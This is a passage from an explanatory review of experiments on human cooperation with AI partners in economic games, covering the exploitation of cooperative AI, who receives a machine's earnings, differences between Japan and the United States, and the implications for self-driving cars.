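| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that there was little broken cooperation left to repair, because GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in almost all of those games. Participants still seem to have learned something about their partner without chat, since both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

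With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. This difference was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The result is evidence that people can cooperate with a known AI at least as much as with a person. It doesn't show that conversation removes the machine penalty, because Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people playing without chat and so can't tell whether there was a penalty in this game without conversation.

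Unlike Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, they also didn't separate the partner's true identity from its stated one. GPT-5.2 was more cooperative than a typical person, and it wrote long messages about strategy where people often wrote a couple of words. Suppose its play and messages raised cooperation by 15 points while the AI label lowered it by 7. The result would be the same 8-point advantage, and the label's negative effect would go undetected.

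Practical differences between the conditions make the results less certain. Participants had up to 120 seconds to chat with the AI each round but only 40 seconds with a person, because the model took time to reply. The two conditions with AI chat took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so comparing chat with no chat, or AI with human partners, also means comparing laboratories. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain much of a gap of 8 points.

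The researchers also estimated that the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each used by 40% of participants. These strategies lead to the same choices until someone defects, and fewer than one in six rounds in the AI condition came after a defection. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that people would have kept cooperating with an AI that defected.

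Participants had little to gain by exploiting the AI. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. The temptation to defect was therefore 7 points and the risk of cooperating was 17, so a conversation that reassured people about the risk could greatly increase cooperation. GPT-5.2 also retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average when there was no chat. A participant who defected gained 7 points once and then lost 13 in every round that both players defected, so cooperation was the better choice even for someone who would feel no guilt about exploiting a machine.

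## Games played once: do people exploit a cooperative AI?

In repeated games, it is often unclear whether people who defect against an AI are exploiting it or reacting to its earlier moves. Karpus and colleagues therefore tested the distrust and exploitation explanations with one-shot games, in nine online experiments in 2019 and 2020. The 1,975 participants, all in the United States, each played one game once and, in all but the last experiment, also predicted what their partner would do. They received 50 cents for taking part and up to $2 more, depending on the outcome. The researchers told them truthfully whether their partner was another participant or an AI, which they described as "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices".

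The researchers recorded how often people cooperated with one another in each game, then programmed the AI to cooperate at the same rate. Most participants who faced the AI read that its developers were making it sensitive to outcomes, much as people are. This description could have led participants to expect humanlike cooperation, so the researchers left it out of two later experiments. Participants still did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from a person.

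### The Trust game

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points (60 cents), or cooperate and let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then cooperate, so that both get 70 points, or defect, taking 100 points and leaving the first player with nothing.

The first player takes a risk by cooperating. If they care only about money, the risk is worth taking when the chance the second player will cooperate is above 43%, because 43% of 70 points is about 30. The second player takes no risk, since they already know the first player has cooperated. Distrust therefore can't explain why a second player defects.

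Among the 403 people who played this game, first players cooperated about as often with an AI (78%) as with a human (74%). Second players returned a human's cooperation 75% of the time and an AI's only 34%. Yet before learning the first player's move, 79% of them had predicted that a human would cooperate and 83% that an AI would.

This is strong evidence of algorithm exploitation. Only 150 second players made the choice, but the gap of about 42 percentage points is far larger than its margin of error of about 15 points either way. *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) found a gap in the same direction in a pre-registered Trust game experiment with 539 people.

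At these rates, a human first player who cooperates earns 53 points on average, but an AI that cooperates earns only 24, less than the 30 it could have secured by ending the game. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from interacting with people may learn to predict less cooperation and become less cooperative themselves.

### When the partner's choice is unknown

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, participants chose without knowing what their partner would do. Defecting against a cooperator earned 30 points more than cooperating, as it did for second players in the Trust game. The table shows the results of the four games from 2019, including the Stag Hunt, which tested a different explanation.

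| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences between what participants expected from human and AI partners was statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap in cooperation came from participants who expected their partner to cooperate. Of these, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Among those who expected defection, the rates calculated from the published counts were almost identical, at 17% with a human and 16% with an AI. Somewhat fewer people expected cooperation from the AI, but this could explain only about 3 points of the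 13-point gap in cooperation.

In Chicken, 73% of people who expected a human partner to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 57% of those who expected an AI partner to cooperate. Among people who expected their partner to defect, 53% cooperated with an AI and 62% with a human. Exploitation doesn't explain this second difference, but it may be due to chance, since the two groups had only 30 and 34 members.

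The statistical evidence from these two games is weaker than from the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.028 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken using one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible here because both explanations predicted less cooperation with AI, but the researchers report pre-registering only the five later experiments. However, two separate groups of about 200 people showed almost the same drop of 13 points, and chance is a less convincing explanation for both results than for either alone.

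When another 214 people played Chicken against an AI in 2020, more of them cooperated than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious and more willing to cooperate during the pandemic. They had no new pairs of people play each other at the same time, so it is hard to know how much each factor contributed.

### A wish to beat the machine?

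People might defect against an AI because they want to finish ahead of it, rather than because they want more money. Defecting against a cooperator achieves both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but not in the Stag Hunt. In that game, each player gets 100 points if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes 50 points ahead, but with 50 fewer points than they would get by cooperating.

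Few people made that trade. Cooperation was only 6 points lower with an AI than with a human (see table), and the difference was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that competitiveness can't be the main reason people cooperate less with AI in the other games.

The result rules out a wish to win so strong that many people would pay a dollar to satisfy it. A milder wish could still affect choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where finishing ahead also earns more money. Among participants who expected cooperation in the Stag Hunt, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI, a difference that is significant on the one-tailed test used for the other games. Karpus and colleagues attribute it to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. If they are right, participants did distrust the AI a little after all, and doubt about the partner is a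 good reason to defect in this game.

Even people who cooperated equally often with both partners seemed to have different motives. When participants explained their choices, those who had cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interests, and less likely to mention mutual benefit, than those who had cooperated with a human.

### Exploiting an act of kindness

A first player in the Trust game may cooperate selfishly, hoping to get 70 points instead of 30. A second player could reason that such a partner has done them no favour. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed the Reciprocity game, in which cooperation by the second player could only be kind:

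1. Player one either ends the game or passes the decision to player two.
2. Player two either ends the game or passes the decision back. Passing it back is risky and can't earn player two more than ending the game would.
3. Player one either splits the money equally, so that each player gets $1, or takes $2 and leaves player two with nothing.

Player one passed the decision to a human partner 86% of the time and to an AI 91%, which suggests similar trust in both. When the partner passed it back, 43% of participants split the money with a human, but only 22% with an AI. This difference would also be significant on a two-tailed test (p of about 0.02), though only 100 people reached the final decision.

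After each game, participants rated how they felt about the outcome. Those who took all the money in the Reciprocity game felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people from exploiting one another, but it doesn't show that guilt caused the difference in how they treated humans and AIs. People who would have felt guiltiest probably split the money, so their feelings about exploitation are missing from the comparison.

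Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap. People may cooperate because they see both sides giving something up for a shared benefit. If they think a machine merely follows its programming, they may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice they need to match. The researchers also doubt that people simply treat AI as an outsider. In earlier studies, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them, but low expectations did not explain the gap here.

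### Who gets the machine's money?

The main objection to these experiments is that a machine has no use for money. A second player who cooperates with a person in the Trust game gives up 60 cents so the partner can have $1.40. With an AI, the participant gives up the same amount, perhaps for nobody's benefit. Defecting may then be a sensible way to avoid waste, which would make it more surprising that a third of second players still cooperated.

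Von Schenk and colleagues at the Center for Humans and Machines tested how much it matters where a machine's earnings go. They reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 gave participants no information about this. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions while the others mostly just received money.

Some participants played the Dictator Game, in which one player chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. Each made 30 choices between two divisions, one of which was better for the participant. Others played a game in which the partner first decided whether to let them make such a choice. The researchers varied what they told participants about who would receive the partner's earnings. The table shows how often participants chose the less selfish division in both games combined.

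| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Human, who keeps them | 29.9% |
| Machine, earnings go to another participant (a token player) | 24.3% |
| Machine, earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, participants told nothing | 14.5% |
| Machine, which keeps them | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody receives them | 9.4% |

*Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested whether people share more with a machine when a real person, called a token player, receives its earnings. In the Dictator Game, a token player "almost doubles" people's willingness to share compared with giving them no information. Across both games, it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between a human partner and a machine participants knew nothing about. Part of the gap remained, even though a real person would receive the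 money whether the partner was a human or a machine with a token player.

Participants who were not told who would receive the machine's money tended to believe what suited them. After the game, 42% said that nobody would receive it, a belief that makes it easier to keep more for oneself. Among 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play, only 18% thought so.

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people cared about a partner who was earning less than they were. In their model, a player in this position values an outcome as

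(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

where w is the weight given to the partner's payoff. The estimates were 0.35 for a human, 0.24 for a machine with a token player, and about zero when no person would benefit or participants had no information. Kind treatment by a human partner added another 0.13, and the effect did not differ significantly when a token player received a machine's money.

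These estimates give a rough idea of how a token player might affect the Trust game. A second player values defecting at 100 × (1 − w) and cooperating at 70, so they cooperate only if w is above 0.3. After a kind move, w would be about 0.48 for a human and 0.37 for a machine with a token player, both above the threshold. For a machine that earns money for nobody, w would be far too low. The estimates are averages from different games, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that a token player could remove much of the gap.

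Karpus and colleagues partly answer the objection. In their 2020 replications of the Trust game and Chicken, they told half the participants that the AI's earnings would go "to the institution which the AI represents". Second players in the Trust game still exploited the AI more than they exploited a human. But the researchers acknowledge that an institution is not the same as a particular person, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an AI with a token player, a person who receives its earnings.

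Experiments in which an AI acts for a person are a closer test, and their results conflict. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation between human and artificial partners in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. In repeated games, people cooperated less with the artificial partner and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), ChatGPT made decisions in place of a human partner, and participants' responses to it lowered payoffs in all five games. PsyPost reports that these participants expected the AI to be self-serving, so distrust may have played a larger part there. People therefore don't always treat an AI as they would a human partner, even when a person benefits from its decisions, and their expectations may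 depend on which AI they have in mind.

### Japan and the United States

If people exploit machines only because machines can't use money, they should do so wherever they play the same game. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who played the same games in 2019.

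| Share who cooperated | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player: Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Trust, second player: United States** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Japan** | 41% | 42% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: United States** | 49% | 36% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant, but the study's abstract describes exploitation as "absent in Japan", which is stronger than the evidence allows. When the researchers combined the second players in the Trust game with those who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

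There is better evidence that people exploit AI less in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game. The odds that an American second player would cooperate with an AI were 0.17 times the odds with a human, compared with 0.65 times in Japan. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Participants' guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at an average of 1.5 for a human partner and 0.7 for an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. Karpus and colleagues suggest that such feelings may discourage people in Japan from exploiting AI, but describe the link as only a correlation. They also suggest that Japanese participants may be more likely than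 Americans to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings, in which case the objection about money would still apply.

The researchers also recruited the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2019 but the Japanese participants through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in 2021. The countries' results could therefore differ because the platforms attract different people or because attitudes changed in between. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Americans were still exploiting AI in the Trust game in 2020, but a difference between platforms is harder to rule out.

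### From games to self-driving cars

Karpus and colleagues apply their findings to traffic, arguing that if drivers refuse to let self-driving cars join from side roads, the cars will cause queues there instead of making transport easier. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), Karpus asks whether such a car should be "less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful". In their 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues add that driverless taxis are likely to become established in Tokyo before New York if the laboratory results hold on the road.

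An experiment with language models gives some support to the idea that people cooperate more with an AI that is less accommodating. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people exchanged messages with a new partner in each round and knew whether it was a machine. They cooperated as much with agents that acted fairly as with humans, but less with agents that almost always cooperated.

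A self-driving car has less freedom to respond in this way, because it must avoid collisions even with drivers who behave badly. This gives drivers more reason to push ahead of it than of a human driver, even if they care about both equally. In Chicken, defecting gains 30 points if the partner cooperates and loses 20 if the partner doesn't. About 70% of participants expected their partner to cooperate. If that is the chance of cooperation, defecting gains 15 points on average. If the partner is certain to give way, as a car that always brakes would be, defecting gains 30.

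The payoffs on the road may also differ from those in the experiments. An empty car resembles an AI whose earnings go to nobody, but a car with a passenger is closer to a machine with a token player, because the passenger loses time when another driver refuses to give way. The results of von Schenk and colleagues suggest that drivers would treat the car with a passenger more generously if they saw or believed that somebody was inside.
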